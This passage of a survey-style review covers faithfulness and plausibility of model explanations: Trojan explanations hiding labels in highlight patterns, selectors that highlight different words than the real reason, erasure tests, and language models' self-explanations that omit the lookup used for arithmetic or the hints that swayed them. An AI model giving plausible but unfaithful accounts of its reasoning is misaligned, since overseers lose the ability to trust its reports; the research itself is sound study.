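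In what has been called a Trojan explanation, the selector works out the label from the whole text and encodes it in the pattern of highlighting, and the predictor decodes the pattern without using the words. For example, the selector might highlight the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. If it classified "Dull opening, superb ending" as positive, it would highlight "Dull", which would confuse a reader. If it classified "Superb film, weak ending" as positive, it would highlight "Superb", and a reader would have no reason to suspect a code.

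The selector could encode the class without using position, for example by marking commas for one class and full stops for another, or by varying the number of capital letters it selects. It could also signal a class by leaving out any text that points to the others. The design doesn't rule out such codes, because training rewards the modules for correct answers, and a code can produce those as well as selecting real evidence can.

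A Trojan explanation is hard to place in the table. The highlight correctly identifies the words the predictor received, but doesn't show what the predictor did with them. It is easy to read, but readers who assumed the words had their usual meaning would make bad predictions about other reviews. If interpretability means tested understanding, readers approve of the highlight on "Superb" but can't use it. The highlight is therefore an example for one of the table's difficult rows, and it doesn't rely on software to calculate agreement.

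To find out whether real highlights carry such information, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decision from the mask, which records the positions of the highlighted words but not the words themselves. On AGNews, a collection of news stories in four categories, guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Using only the mask, the classifier was right 41.4 and 42.4 per cent of the time for two systems whose modules had been trained together, and 35.35 per cent for FRESH, whose modules are trained separately. Across six datasets, 13 of the 14 results were more than two percentage points above chance. The exception was one system's result on reports of clinical trials, where the classifier scored 33.45 per cent and chance was 33.33.

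In a second test, they counted the punctuation marks, capital letters and words in the highlighted text. In every case they tried, these counts predicted the model's decision better than the same counts from the full text, by 0.8 to 6.6 points.

As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, both tests show only that the information was available, not that the predictor used it as a code. The information could be present without any code. If sports stories tend to give the result in the opening line and business stories give the figures further down, a selector that only picked relevant words would still produce different patterns for the two categories. The comparison with random guessing may also overstate the effect if a model predicts some classes more often than others. Stronger evidence would come from changing the highlighted words while keeping their positions fixed, then checking whether the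 predictor's answer stayed the same.

FRESH trains its modules separately, which gives them less opportunity to develop a shared code. Comparing it with the jointly trained systems therefore provides weak evidence about whether those systems develop one. FRESH's masks were less informative than theirs on four of the six datasets and more informative on the other two.

### A decision made before the highlight

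In the other failure, called the dominant selector, the selector decides on the label for one reason and then highlights different words that will lead the predictor to the same label. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a model classifying the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model wrongly labels it negative because of "Iran", and changing that word to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. But its developers trained the selector to imitate human rationales, and people avoid giving the name of a country as a reason for disliking a film. The selector therefore highlights "disappointed" instead.

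In this example, "disappointed" is a less reliable sign of a bad review than "Iran", since people also write "not disappointed". The predictor can still rely on the word because the selector's hidden decision makes it more reliable. Suppose that 60 per cent of reviews containing "disappointed" are negative. A predictor that saw the word in all of them would be right 60 per cent of the time. But if the selector passes the word on only after classifying a review as negative, and is right in 90 per cent of those cases, the predictor will be right 90 per cent of the time when it sees the word.

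This explanation reads easily and agrees with human judgment, but it conceals the reason for the decision. It accurately describes the predictor, which received only "disappointed", but not the whole system. An erasure test can therefore give opposite results depending on where the researcher applies it. The predictor's output depends entirely on the highlighted word. But if the researcher deleted "disappointed" from the original review, the selector would still respond to "Iran" and would probably pass on another negative word.

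The review of Iran's history is an invented example. It shows that the design allows this behavior, but Jacovi and Goldberg don't show that a trained model behaved this way. They also imagine a long, mixed review of a book holder. One model highlights only "nice", while another highlights enough of the text to serve as a summary. The single word is easier to read, but it reveals almost nothing about how the model weighed the complaints against the praise. A customer who wanted to argue that the product's sturdiness was irrelevant couldn't tell from that word whether sturdiness had affected the model's decision.

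Jacovi and Goldberg attribute both failures to a mismatch between what a highlight does and the intentions people read into it. They propose reversing the order so that the model classifies the full text before a selector looks for a highlight, which means the selector can no longer influence the decision. The system accepts the highlight only if the model assigns the same label to the highlight alone.

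The film classifier labels the usual review positive and gives the same label to "Spielberg" alone and to "superb" alone, so explanations A and B would both pass the check. Passing shows that the highlighted words can produce the label on their own, but not that they were the main reason for the review's label.

Jacovi and Goldberg choose among the many highlights that pass by comparing the model's label with an alternative. In one example, a model misclassified a business story about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology. It would have classified the story correctly without the headline, but restoring "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to bring back the error. A developer learns much more from this than from a highlight that merely supports the wrong label.

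### Possible combinations and typical ones

Examples like these show that the criteria are logically independent. One faithful explanation that nobody would have given is enough to prove that faithfulness doesn't guarantee agreement, and one unfaithful explanation that people would have given proves that the converse fails too. Examples in all eight rows show that an explanation's results on any two criteria don't determine its result on the third.

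Two criteria can be correlated even if some explanations meet one and fail the other. They are statistically independent only if knowing an explanation's score on one does not help predict its score on the other. Height and weight, for example, are correlated even though some tall people weigh less than some short people. Similarly, faithful explanations might usually agree with people, with some exceptions. If the correlation were strong enough, researchers could sometimes replace a score that is hard to measure with one that is easier to measure. Only data can show how strongly the criteria are correlated, and the answer may depend on whether researchers compare explanation methods, individual explanations or whole models.

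### Comparing explanation methods

The most detailed comparison of methods is *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), by Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues. They used three datasets, which consisted of sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets. On each one they trained a convolutional network, an LSTM (which reads a text in order) and the transformer BERT. They explained every network's predictions with nine methods and averaged the results over five training runs.

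They measured agreement by average precision. To measure faithfulness, they masked the words that a method ranked highest, starting with 10 per cent and continuing until every word was masked, and recorded how well the network performed at each step. The faithfulness score is the area under the resulting curve. A lower score is better, because performance should fall quickly if the method has found the words the network relies on.

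The paper's appendix gives both scores for every method. The table shows a selection.

| Data and network | Explanation method | Agreement (higher is better) | Faithfulness score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, convolutional | Random scores | 0.573 | 56.45 |
| Tweets, convolutional | Shapley sampling | 0.789 | 64.72 |
| Tweets, convolutional | Guided backpropagation, averaged | 0.501 | 44.93 |
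| Tweets, convolutional | Saliency, L2 | 0.815 | 35.67 |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | Random scores | 0.297 | 56.05 |
| Sentence pairs, BERT | Input × Gradient, L2 | 0.624 | 37.05 |

Shapley sampling estimates each word's average effect when it joins different groups of other words. Its scores agreed well with people on the tweets but were less faithful than random scores. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method, beat random scores on faithfulness but not on agreement. These gaps are several times larger than the variation between training runs.

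"Averaged" and "L2" are two ways to get a single score for each word. Gradient methods assign many numbers to a word, one for each dimension of its internal representation. Researchers can average these numbers or take their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging smooths out the differences between words. This seemingly minor choice can therefore move a method from one row of the eight-way table to another.

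They conclude that agreement and faithfulness are separate properties, and that nobody should use agreement to estimate faithfulness. The extreme cases support this, but the same appendix shows that the two often go together. On the sentence pairs with BERT, Input × Gradient with the L2 norm was the best of the nine methods on both criteria. The rank correlation between agreement and faithfulness across the nine methods was about 0.76 in that case, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.63 for the convolutional network on tweets, even though the clearest counterexamples came from that case, and only 0.13 for the same kind of network on film reviews. These figures are rough because several of the methods are near-duplicates, but they suggest that agreement carries some information about faithfulness.

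The faithfulness scores also have the usual weaknesses of erasure tests. Such tests tend to favour occlusion, which ranked first in the recent study of scanned documents but did worse than random on the tweets with the convolutional network (61.17 against 56.45). Sun similarly warns that conclusions about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models.

This comparison leaves out human interpretability. Atanasova and colleagues assume that explanations with high agreement are easier for users to understand, but they did not test this. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) adds automatic measures of simulatability and complexity and keeps them separate from faithfulness and agreement. The closest evidence from human participants is Colin and colleagues' finding that erasure scores did not predict how useful heat maps were.

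### Comparing individual explanations and whole models

A method can do well on both criteria overall even if its most faithful explanations aren't the ones that agree best with people. Basu and Chakraborty tested this in 2026 with three language models (GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral) and two explanation methods on Camburu and colleagues' sentence pairs. For each explanation, they measured how much the top fifth of the words overlapped with the human rationale. They scored faithfulness by a "win rate", the percentage of random selections of equal size that preserved less of the prediction than those words did.

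The correlation between overlap and win rate was close to zero in all six combinations of model and method, ranging from −0.018 to 0.033. Each calculation used 351 to 493 explanations. The researchers estimate that about 400 explanations gave them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.14 or more, so they can't rule out a smaller one. Even a correlation of 0.14 would be of little practical use, since one score would account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the other.

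This is the best direct evidence for statistical independence, but it comes from a single dataset, and a correlation near zero rules out only a linear relationship. The GPT-2 results also add little, because with the prompts listed in the paper's appendix, the model labelled only 31 to 34 per cent of the sentence pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing among three answers. We have little reason to expect a model that can't do the task to rely more on the words people mark.

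Noise in the faithfulness scores could also hide a real correlation. Basu and Chakraborty's main finding is that such scores depend on how the test removes words. For another model, Llama 3.2, the average win rate on the same task was 86.4 per cent when they deleted the other words and 42.6 per cent when they replaced them with words from other texts. For the three models in the correlation analysis, the two methods gave win rates less than five points apart when the researchers used attention weights as the explanation. The choice of method therefore probably doesn't explain the result, although the scores of individual explanations may still be unreliable.

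When different models are compared, however, faithfulness and plausibility can go together. *LExT* (2025) scores the written explanations of several language models on medical questions. Llama and Gemma did well on both criteria, while Phi 3.5 and Meditron did badly on both. More capable models may produce better explanations in every respect, so this pattern doesn't show that making an explanation more plausible would also make it more faithful.

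In *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa to recognise biased sentences in American news, using a dataset in which experts had highlighted the biased wording. They measured agreement by comparing attention-based word scores with the experts' highlights. To assess faithfulness, they masked the highlighted words, which disrupted the model's internal signals, then restored the original signals in a few attention heads (the components that pass information between words). They counted those heads as a faithful account of how the model separated biased from unbiased sentences if restoring them recovered most of its ability to do so.

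Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy, agreement and this kind of faithfulness describe different aspects of a model and need separate evaluation. However, they scored agreement on a ranking of words and faithfulness on a set of attention heads. Because these are two different explanations, the results can show that a model does well in one respect and badly in another, but not that a particular explanation does.

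### Testing human rationales for faithfulness

Also in 2020, Carton and colleagues took the opposite approach. They started with explanations that agree perfectly with people, the human rationales themselves, and used erasure tests to measure their faithfulness. Their six datasets cover personal attacks on Wikipedia, two sets of film reviews, reading comprehension, fact-checking, and the sentence pairs from Camburu and colleagues. They trained logistic regression, a random forest, an LSTM and RoBERTa on each dataset.

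Human rationales often scored poorly on faithfulness. Even for RoBERTa, their comprehensiveness was only about 0.3 to 0.5, and for the older models it was much lower. Their sufficiency was usually lower for RoBERTa than for simpler, less accurate models. The rationales were the same for every model, so their agreement with people stayed perfect while their faithfulness scores changed.

The unadjusted sufficiency score tends to be higher for models that make less confident predictions, so the weaker models' higher scores don't show that better models rely less on the evidence people use. Suppose that logistic regression gives a review a 0.6 probability of being positive and gives an empty text 0.5. An empty highlight would then have a sufficiency of 1 − (0.6 − 0.5), or 0.9. If RoBERTa gives the same review 0.99 and an empty text 0.5, the empty highlight scores only 0.51. On one of the film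 datasets, logistic regression's probabilities were often between 0.5 and 0.7. The apparent advantage of the weaker models disappeared after the rescaling described earlier.

Some rationales score low because they leave out relevant text. In one fact-checking example, the claim was that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator's highlight omitted the album's title from the supporting passage, and the highlight's sufficiency score was 0.005. A person reading the highlight would remember what the passage was about, but the model received only the highlighted words.

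A rationale can also be good evidence for the correct answer without reproducing the model's confidence. On four of the six datasets, RoBERTa was more accurate when given only the human rationales than when given the full text, either without retraining or after training on rationales alone. For reading comprehension, accuracy rose although the rationales' sufficiency was only 0.85.

Part of this improvement may come from a human version of the Trojan explanation. Under the annotation rules, annotators could not highlight words in the first sentence of a pair when the two sentences were unrelated, so a model trained on the highlights could learn to identify such pairs from the absence of the first sentence. This was also the dataset on which training on rationales helped significantly.

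Human rationales are thus a reasonable standard for whether an explanation cites good evidence for the right answer, but a poor one for whether it describes the model. An explanation method tuned to match them perfectly would also get their low faithfulness scores. When a benchmark rewards both overlap with human rationales and high erasure scores, improving a method on one measure can make it worse on the other.

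More recent models give equally uneven results. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (*Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, 2025) tested four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters on six datasets, two of which Carton and colleagues also used. They measured how much the probability of the correct label changed when a model received only the rationale instead of the full text. The probability generally fell for BERT, so the surrounding words had been helping. It generally rose for ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size, as if those words had made the prediction harder.

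Kamp and colleagues found that models were usually more accurate on the tenth of texts where removing the context caused the largest fall than on the tenth where it caused the smallest fall or a rise. They had expected the opposite, that models would do best on texts whose rationales were sufficient on their own. They conclude that sufficiency measures the influence of the context more than the quality of the rationale.

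The formula itself may produce some of this pattern. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, removing the context can lower that probability by up to 0.9, but if it starts at 0.2, it can fall by at most 0.2. The largest falls will therefore tend to occur on texts the model had already classified correctly.

Kamp and colleagues also compared two ways of combining several annotators' highlights on a hate speech dataset. Keeping every word that any annotator marked preserved all four models' predictions better than keeping only the words that every annotator marked. Longer highlights have an advantage in this test, but the result also suggests that requiring unanimity can discard words the predictions depend on.

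## Arguments for judging the criteria separately or combining them as explainability

An explanation that matches people's own reasons may describe the model inaccurately, so people can't usually tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argued in 2020 that people's opinions should play no part in testing faithfulness. Other researchers argue that an explanation must meet several criteria to be of any use, and some combine the criteria in a single score.

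### The argument against human judges of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reasoned. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible case, because it has legal consequences and gives the judge no reason to doubt it. It is also easy to produce, since a program trained on human-written explanations can comment fluently on the model's decisions regardless of how the model reached them.

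Their argument has four premises:

1. To judge whether an explanation is faithful, a person would have to understand how the model decides, and someone who understood that wouldn't need the explanation.
2. For similar reasons, nobody can supply a set of correct explanations to score others against.
3. An explanation method should work for a model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Tests that rely on correct-answer labels bring in people's views of what the model should have done.
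4. If explanations help users make better decisions, this shows only that they look more convincing when the model is right.

They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of the explanation, correct-answer labels or users' success at their task.

The fourth premise is the most surprising, since helping users seems to be the purpose of an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg defend it with an imaginary heat map for text that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Suppose the model classifies 80 of 100 film reviews correctly. Users who accept all its answers will be right 80 times. Users who see the maps could be right every time by accepting an answer when the map marks words and reversing it when the map marks punctuation. But because the marks are random, the maps don't show which words influenced the model.

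No real system would detect its own errors so reliably. But Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any correlation between how convincing the explanations are and how often the model is right will help users to some extent. Jin and colleagues' formula for a person and a model working together implies the same thing, because it doesn't include faithfulness.

### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

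If researchers keep choosing methods by how people respond to them, the methods may change. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) calls an explanation descriptive if it matches the model as closely as its format allows, and persuasive if it gives up some of that accuracy to suit the reader's preferences, knowledge or limits. Persuasion in this sense includes simplifying an explanation, so it does not imply dishonesty.

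Herman argues that human evaluation pushes explanation methods away from accuracy and towards satisfying readers. People understand and trust an explanation more when it fits what they already expect, so a method whose explanations match their expectations can outscore a more accurate one, even if the expectations are wrong. The highest-scoring methods get published, and other researchers build on them without necessarily knowing why they scored well. After several rounds, the field could have methods that are very good at satisfying readers, although nobody set out to build them. Herman thinks this matters less in machine translation, where the goal is to match human performance anyway.

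This is an argument about incentives, and Herman offers no measurements of how methods have changed. Han and colleagues' experiment supports one step of the argument, since doctors trusted a model more when an unfaithful heat map marked the part of the lung they expected. How far methods drift would also depend on the kind of human evaluation. Explanations that match people's expectations do well when people are asked which explanation they prefer, but do badly when people have to predict the model's next output and those expectations are wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg cite Herman's paper when they distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, although their later paper's reference list marks it as withdrawn.

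Herman's main proposal is to produce explanations in two steps. A program first builds the most accurate explanation it can, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep. A second step adapts it for readers, for example by removing everything below the tenth level. Researchers can evaluate the first step by computer and use studies with people only for the second.

Separating the two steps also lets the designer measure how much faithfulness is lost in the adaptation. For the film classifier, the first step would produce the table of 30,000 weights. Showing readers only the three nonzero rows would lose no faithfulness. If the designer also removed "Spielberg" because readers found it odd, a comparison with the full table would show that the explanation omits a word the classifier uses.

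Her other proposal is to include the reader's expectations in the formula that the explanation method optimises. The added penalty is

C × Σ (what the user expects − what the explanation predicts)²

where C runs from 0 to 1 and represents how far users trust their own judgment over the explanation. Suppose a user assumes that the film classifier ignores directors' names, and so expects a probability of 0.378 for "Dull Spielberg film". The classifier's actual output is 0.818. If the method adds this penalty to its squared error and C is 0.5, the best-scoring explanation implies a probability of 0.671, which is neither what the user expects nor what the classifier does. The advantage is that the designer chose the distortion and can remove it by setting C to zero. Herman acknowledges that any preference missing from the formula would still bias the result unnoticed.

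### How well the premises hold

The first premise is too strong, because one person may understand a model while another needs it explained. The film classifier's builder knows the weight of "Spielberg" and can see that explanation B, which highlights "superb", omits the decisive word, but customers would still need to be told. Researchers who deliberately train a model to rely on a particular feature are in the same position as the builder, so they are also an exception to the second premise. But nobody has this knowledge of most large networks, which are the models people most want explained.

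A judge can also reject an explanation without understanding the whole model. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan and gives the applicant's surname as the reason. A tester can run the software again with other surnames, and if the decision never changes, the explanation is probably false. The evidence comes from the software's response, whatever the tester thinks of the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg's conclusion therefore holds in a narrower form, which is that people can test faithfulness, but not by judging whether an explanation looks right to them.

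The premise about correct-answer labels is easier to defend. The table shows the effect of deleting "Spielberg" or "dull" from "Dull Spielberg film", which the film classifier wrongly labels positive.

| Deleted word | Change in probability of the classifier's answer (positive) | Change in probability of the correct answer (negative) |
|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg" | −0.440 | +0.440 |
| "dull" | +0.063 | −0.063 |

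"Spielberg" is the important word when importance is measured against the classifier's own answer. Measuring against the correct answer instead makes "dull" appear to be the important word, even though it counted against the classifier's output. The two measurements agree whenever a model is right, so the problem is easy to miss when testing an accurate model.

Some work on faithfulness still uses correct labels. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to train a text classifier together with a program that highlights its reasons. One training objective rewards highlights whose removal lowers the model's confidence in the correct class. It uses the correct class instead of the predicted one because the model's predictions keep changing during training. This choice is practical and matters less as the model becomes more accurate, but it is a clear case of what Jacovi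 and Goldberg warn against.

The ban on human opinion still allows human predictions, as in forward simulation, where people predict the model's output and are checked against what it actually produces. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves list forward simulation among existing faithfulness tests. Hong and Roth go further and describe it as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model.

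*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses language models as the readers. Each reader sees a model's answer about one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and predicts its answer about a similar patient, once with the model's explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

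If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, the gain is one third of the remaining 30 points. The readers' accuracy is measured against the model's answer, not the medically correct one, and they never rate the explanation.

Forward simulation would still give the punctuation heat map a high score if readers saw the explanations of the test cases. A reader who can classify reviews herself could predict that the model agrees with her when the map marks words and disagrees when it marks commas. She would be right every time without learning how the model decides. Hase and Bansal's design prevents this by withholding those explanations. Asking readers how the output will change when particular words are removed would also work, since randomly marked words would not help them predict that.

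*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (Pinto and Paquette, 2024) describes a questionnaire that hardly depends on participants' opinions. It tests explanations of a neural network that detects when students are "gaming" an algebra tutoring program. Participants see a grid of 24 features over five student actions, along with the patterns the network has learned to detect, and predict whether it will flag the student. The features have labels such as "v07" instead of names, so participants can't judge whether a pattern seems plausible. Correct answers show that the patterns predict the network's output and that people can follow them. Pinto and Paquette acknowledge that someone could answer correctly without understanding what the network is for.

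An explanation can pass a simulation test by predicting a model's outputs without describing the process behind them. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* notes that simulation won't necessarily reveal a selector that bases its decision on one reason and highlights a different one.

Researchers still rely on the 2020 argument. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) summarises it as the view that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgment. The study splits written explanations into single claims so that each can be checked. This works for sentences but not for highlights, which contain no explicit claims.

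### What readers take an explanation to mean

In their later paper on this problem, Jacovi and Goldberg call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". One of their examples is a type of network that answers a question by assembling small named modules into a diagram and then running them. The connections in the diagram match the computation exactly, but other researchers had called such diagrams unfaithful when a module didn't do what its name suggested. A reader who relied on the names would misunderstand the network.

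Jacovi and Goldberg borrowed two ideas from psychology to describe what had gone wrong: causal attribution, which identifies the chain of events that produced a behaviour, and social attribution, which is the intention people read into it. People readily see intentions in behaviour. In a well-known 1944 experiment, participants attributed emotions and intentions to animated shapes. Someone who notices that a translation program always makes doctors male may similarly conclude that it "believes" all doctors are men.

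Jacovi and Goldberg then redefine the goal as aligned faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the causal chain behind the decision. It has aligned faithfulness if the model also behaves as the explanation leads people to expect. Designers control the causal chain but not people's expectations, so Jacovi and Goldberg recommend finding out what people will expect and designing the system to match those expectations.

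They list several things that a reader might take a highlight to mean. It can be read as evidence, meaning that the marked words support the decision and are enough to produce it. It can also be read as a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything that informed it. Explanation B is true as evidence, because "superb" would produce a positive label on its own, but false as a summary, because it leaves out "Spielberg". Whether B counts as faithful therefore depends partly on how its readers interpret the highlight.

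The punctuation heat map misleads because its designer presents it as a map of important words, which it is not. It is accurate and very useful if users treat highlighted commas as a warning, although it still doesn't explain the decision. Much as in a Trojan explanation, the information lies in the pattern of marks rather than in the words.

Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, build the same point into their definition of an explanation. They divide it into evidence, which is information taken from the model, and an interpretation, which gives that information a meaning. For example, attention weights are evidence, and "a larger weight means a more important word" is a doubtful interpretation of them. They argue that aligned faithfulness can only be a property of the interpretation, because numbers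 are not claims until someone interprets them.

They also suggest a way to score the whole explanation. For each step of the model's computation, they multiply the share of the step that the evidence covers by the accuracy of the interpretation, then add up the results. A less accurate interpretation can therefore score higher if it covers more. For a single step, an interpretation that is 90 per cent accurate but covers a tenth of the step would score 0.09, while one that is 40 per cent accurate and covers half would score 0.20.

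Aligned faithfulness again depends on people's views, but only in part. Researchers have to ask readers what they would conclude from an explanation, but can then test that conclusion on the model without consulting anyone. Readers may disagree, however. A developer might see a highlight as evidence while a customer sees it as a summary, so the same highlight would be aligned for one and misaligned for the other.

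Shanklin and colleagues agree that a faithfulness test depends on what the explanation is taken to assert, but they don't leave that interpretation entirely to readers. They argue that every test of an attribution or highlight involves three choices: what the explanation asserts about the model, which altered inputs bear on that assertion, and how to combine the results. Infidelity, for example, averages the squared errors. Someone more concerned about rare but serious errors might keep the first two choices and replace the average with the worst case.

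A test can be applied very reliably and still be wrong for its purpose, so each choice in its design has to be justified by the setting. When an American lender refuses credit, for example, the applicant might read the lender's reasons as advice on what to change. That possibility matters for how the lender words the notice, but the law still requires the lender to report the factors it actually considered.

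### Explainability as a combined measure

Jacovi and Goldberg use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably in their 2020 paper, and Chen and colleagues use "interpretable machine learning" as a synonym for explainable AI. "Explainability" does little harm as the name of a research field, but it is less suitable for reporting a result, because a claim that a method "improves explainability" could mean that its explanations became more faithful to the model, easier for people to understand, or closer to human judgment.

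Others use the word for several criteria together. Yang and colleagues divide the evaluation of explainability into plausibility and faithfulness, and include understandability under plausibility. In *UNIREX*, the "explainability objectives" are likewise faithfulness and plausibility, and the method trains for both by adding them to the ordinary training objective:

total = task error + a × faithfulness error + b × plausibility error

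The weights a and b set how much each criterion counts, and plausibility here means overlap with human rationales.

The results are a good argument for pursuing the criteria together. In one comparison, a version trained only for faithfulness had a comprehensiveness of 0.292 and an agreement score of 48 per cent. A version trained for both had 0.319 and 86 per cent, with slightly higher task accuracy. The difference in comprehensiveness is small compared with the variation between runs, and the two versions selected highlights differently. Even so, agreement rose greatly with no sign of a loss in faithfulness.

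Combining the scores afterwards is harder to defend. Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues rescale each score so that the worst method in the comparison gets 0 and the best gets 1, then average the results for faithfulness, agreement and task performance. A version of *UNIREX* trained for agreement alone had the worst faithfulness among the methods trained on human rationales. It did so well on agreement and task performance that its combined score was still higher than that of every method from earlier research.

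The rescaling causes a further problem, because a method's combined score depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose method X scores 0.3 for faithfulness and 0.6 for agreement, and method Y scores 0.2 and 0.8. Averaging just these two criteria, a third method can decide which of them wins:

| Third method's scores | X's combined score | Y's combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness 0.2, agreement 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
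| Faithfulness 0, agreement 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

In Pinto and Paquette's framework, explainability requires both faithfulness and intelligibility. They argue that a useful explanation has to reach a minimum level of each, so an explanation can't make up for being false by being very clear. They accept that faithfulness needn't be perfect, but don't say what either minimum is.

The weakest part of Pinto and Paquette's framework is the claim that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, which Jin and colleagues dispute. Pinto and Paquette say that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a problem with the model. Suppose a network labels a student disengaged because she solved a problem correctly, and the explanation accurately describes this. Under the framework this explanation would be useless, yet the developer would understand it immediately and know what to fix.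 In their own questionnaire, Pinto and Paquette ask people to use patterns made of unnamed features, which nobody could find plausible, although they say that this tests only a surface level of understanding. They similarly make stability a prerequisite for faithfulness, but concede that an overfitted model might have faithful explanations that are unstable.

The choice between an average and a minimum can change which explanation wins. Suppose a bank is comparing four explanations of a refused loan, with these invented scores:

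| Explanation | Faithfulness | Interpretability | Agreement | Average | Lowest of the three | Lower of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassuring paragraph | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | **0.67** | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Short summary | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | **0.60** | 0.60 |
| One blunt reason: the postcode | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | **0.90** |
| Full formula | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

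Averaging the three scores ranks the reassuring paragraph first, although it is almost entirely false. Taking the lowest score exposes that failure, but it also ranks the blunt reason last, because nobody would consider a postcode a good reason to refuse a loan. The applicant and the regulator need to know exactly that reason, so taking the minimum works well only if agreement is left out. It also treats 0.6 for faithfulness and 0.6 for interpretability as equally good, even though the scores come from entirely different tests.

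### Letting the use decide the weights

Defenders of a combined score can reply that the bank used the wrong weights. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 people recruited online as potential users of an investment tool. Participants rated the importance of 12 criteria from 1 to 5 for different tasks, such as auditing a model or deciding whether to follow its advice.

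Faithfulness had the highest average rating overall, at 4.31. It also rated highest for auditing, at 4.66, well above ease of understanding at 3.60. For assessing what a system can and can't do, ease of understanding rated slightly higher than faithfulness, at 4.24 compared with 4.10. One expert explained that leaving out some details may help newcomers, which is a reason to accept an incomplete explanation but not a false one. Consistency with what the reader already knows, the criterion closest to human agreement, rated near the bottom overall. Both groups also wanted explanations to state their limitations, a criterion that none of the combined measures above includes.

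Liao and colleagues suggest using such ratings to set the weights in a weighted sum. Applying the average ratings directly to the bank's four explanations, with consistency standing in for agreement, gives these scores:

| Explanation | Weighted for auditing | Weighted for assessing capability |
|---|---|---|
| Reassuring paragraph | 0.61 | **0.66** |
| Short summary | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| One blunt reason: the postcode | **0.64** | 0.62 |
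| Full formula | 0.59 | 0.54 |

The weights change the order, so the blunt reason now ranks first for auditing, but the reassuring paragraph is only 0.03 behind and still ranks first for assessing capability. The ratings make poor weights because people rated nearly everything as fairly important, which leaves the weights close to equal. A designer could exaggerate the differences, but she would then be relying more on her own judgment than on the survey. Liao and colleagues also caution that their samples were small and that people's stated priorities may not match what they need in practice.

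The purpose can instead determine which criteria have a minimum and how high it should be. If the bank required a faithfulness of at least 0.8, only the blunt reason and the full formula would remain. An auditor with time to study the formula could choose it because it is complete, while an applicant would need the blunt reason. Chen and colleagues draw a similar contrast. Someone vetting a system that predicts medical risk may want a complete account of the model and be willing to spend time on it. A loan applicant needs a reasonably short list of things to change, each of which would affect the decision.

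## Explanations and reasoning that language models write about themselves

A language model can give fluent reasons for opposite answers to the same question. In an example from *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, a model had to decide whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was (A) implausible or (B) plausible. It chose B, explaining that throw-ins are common in football. When researchers swapped the options, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders like Silva don't usually take throw-ins. Both explanations are easy to follow and sound like something a football fan might say, but neither mentions the order of the options, the only thing that had changed.

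### Why self-explanations sound convincing

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* attributes this fluency to training. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, in which people often give reasons. Developers then adjust the models using people's ratings of their responses, and train them to fit each response to the question. This training favours explanations that resemble good human ones, without checking them against the computation behind the answer. Herman worried that researchers would select persuasive explanation methods by testing them on people. A similar selection of self-explanations happens during training.

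Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, write that language models tend to agree with their users, so their explanations often fit what the user already believes. They also doubt that a model can report how it reached an answer, because it generates the explanation in the same way as the answer and has no record of the computation. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer.

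A language model's explanation of its own reasoning can be wrong even for a simple sum. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined a calculation with something like a lookup table, which gave the rough result of adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, as children learn at school. That explanation is clear and matches what most people would say, but it leaves out the lookup.

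### How the hint test works

The hint test checks whether a model's chain of thought mentions an influence that researchers have deliberately added. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, applied it to 12 reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint.
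2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. If its answer changes to that option, Young counts the hint as having influenced it.
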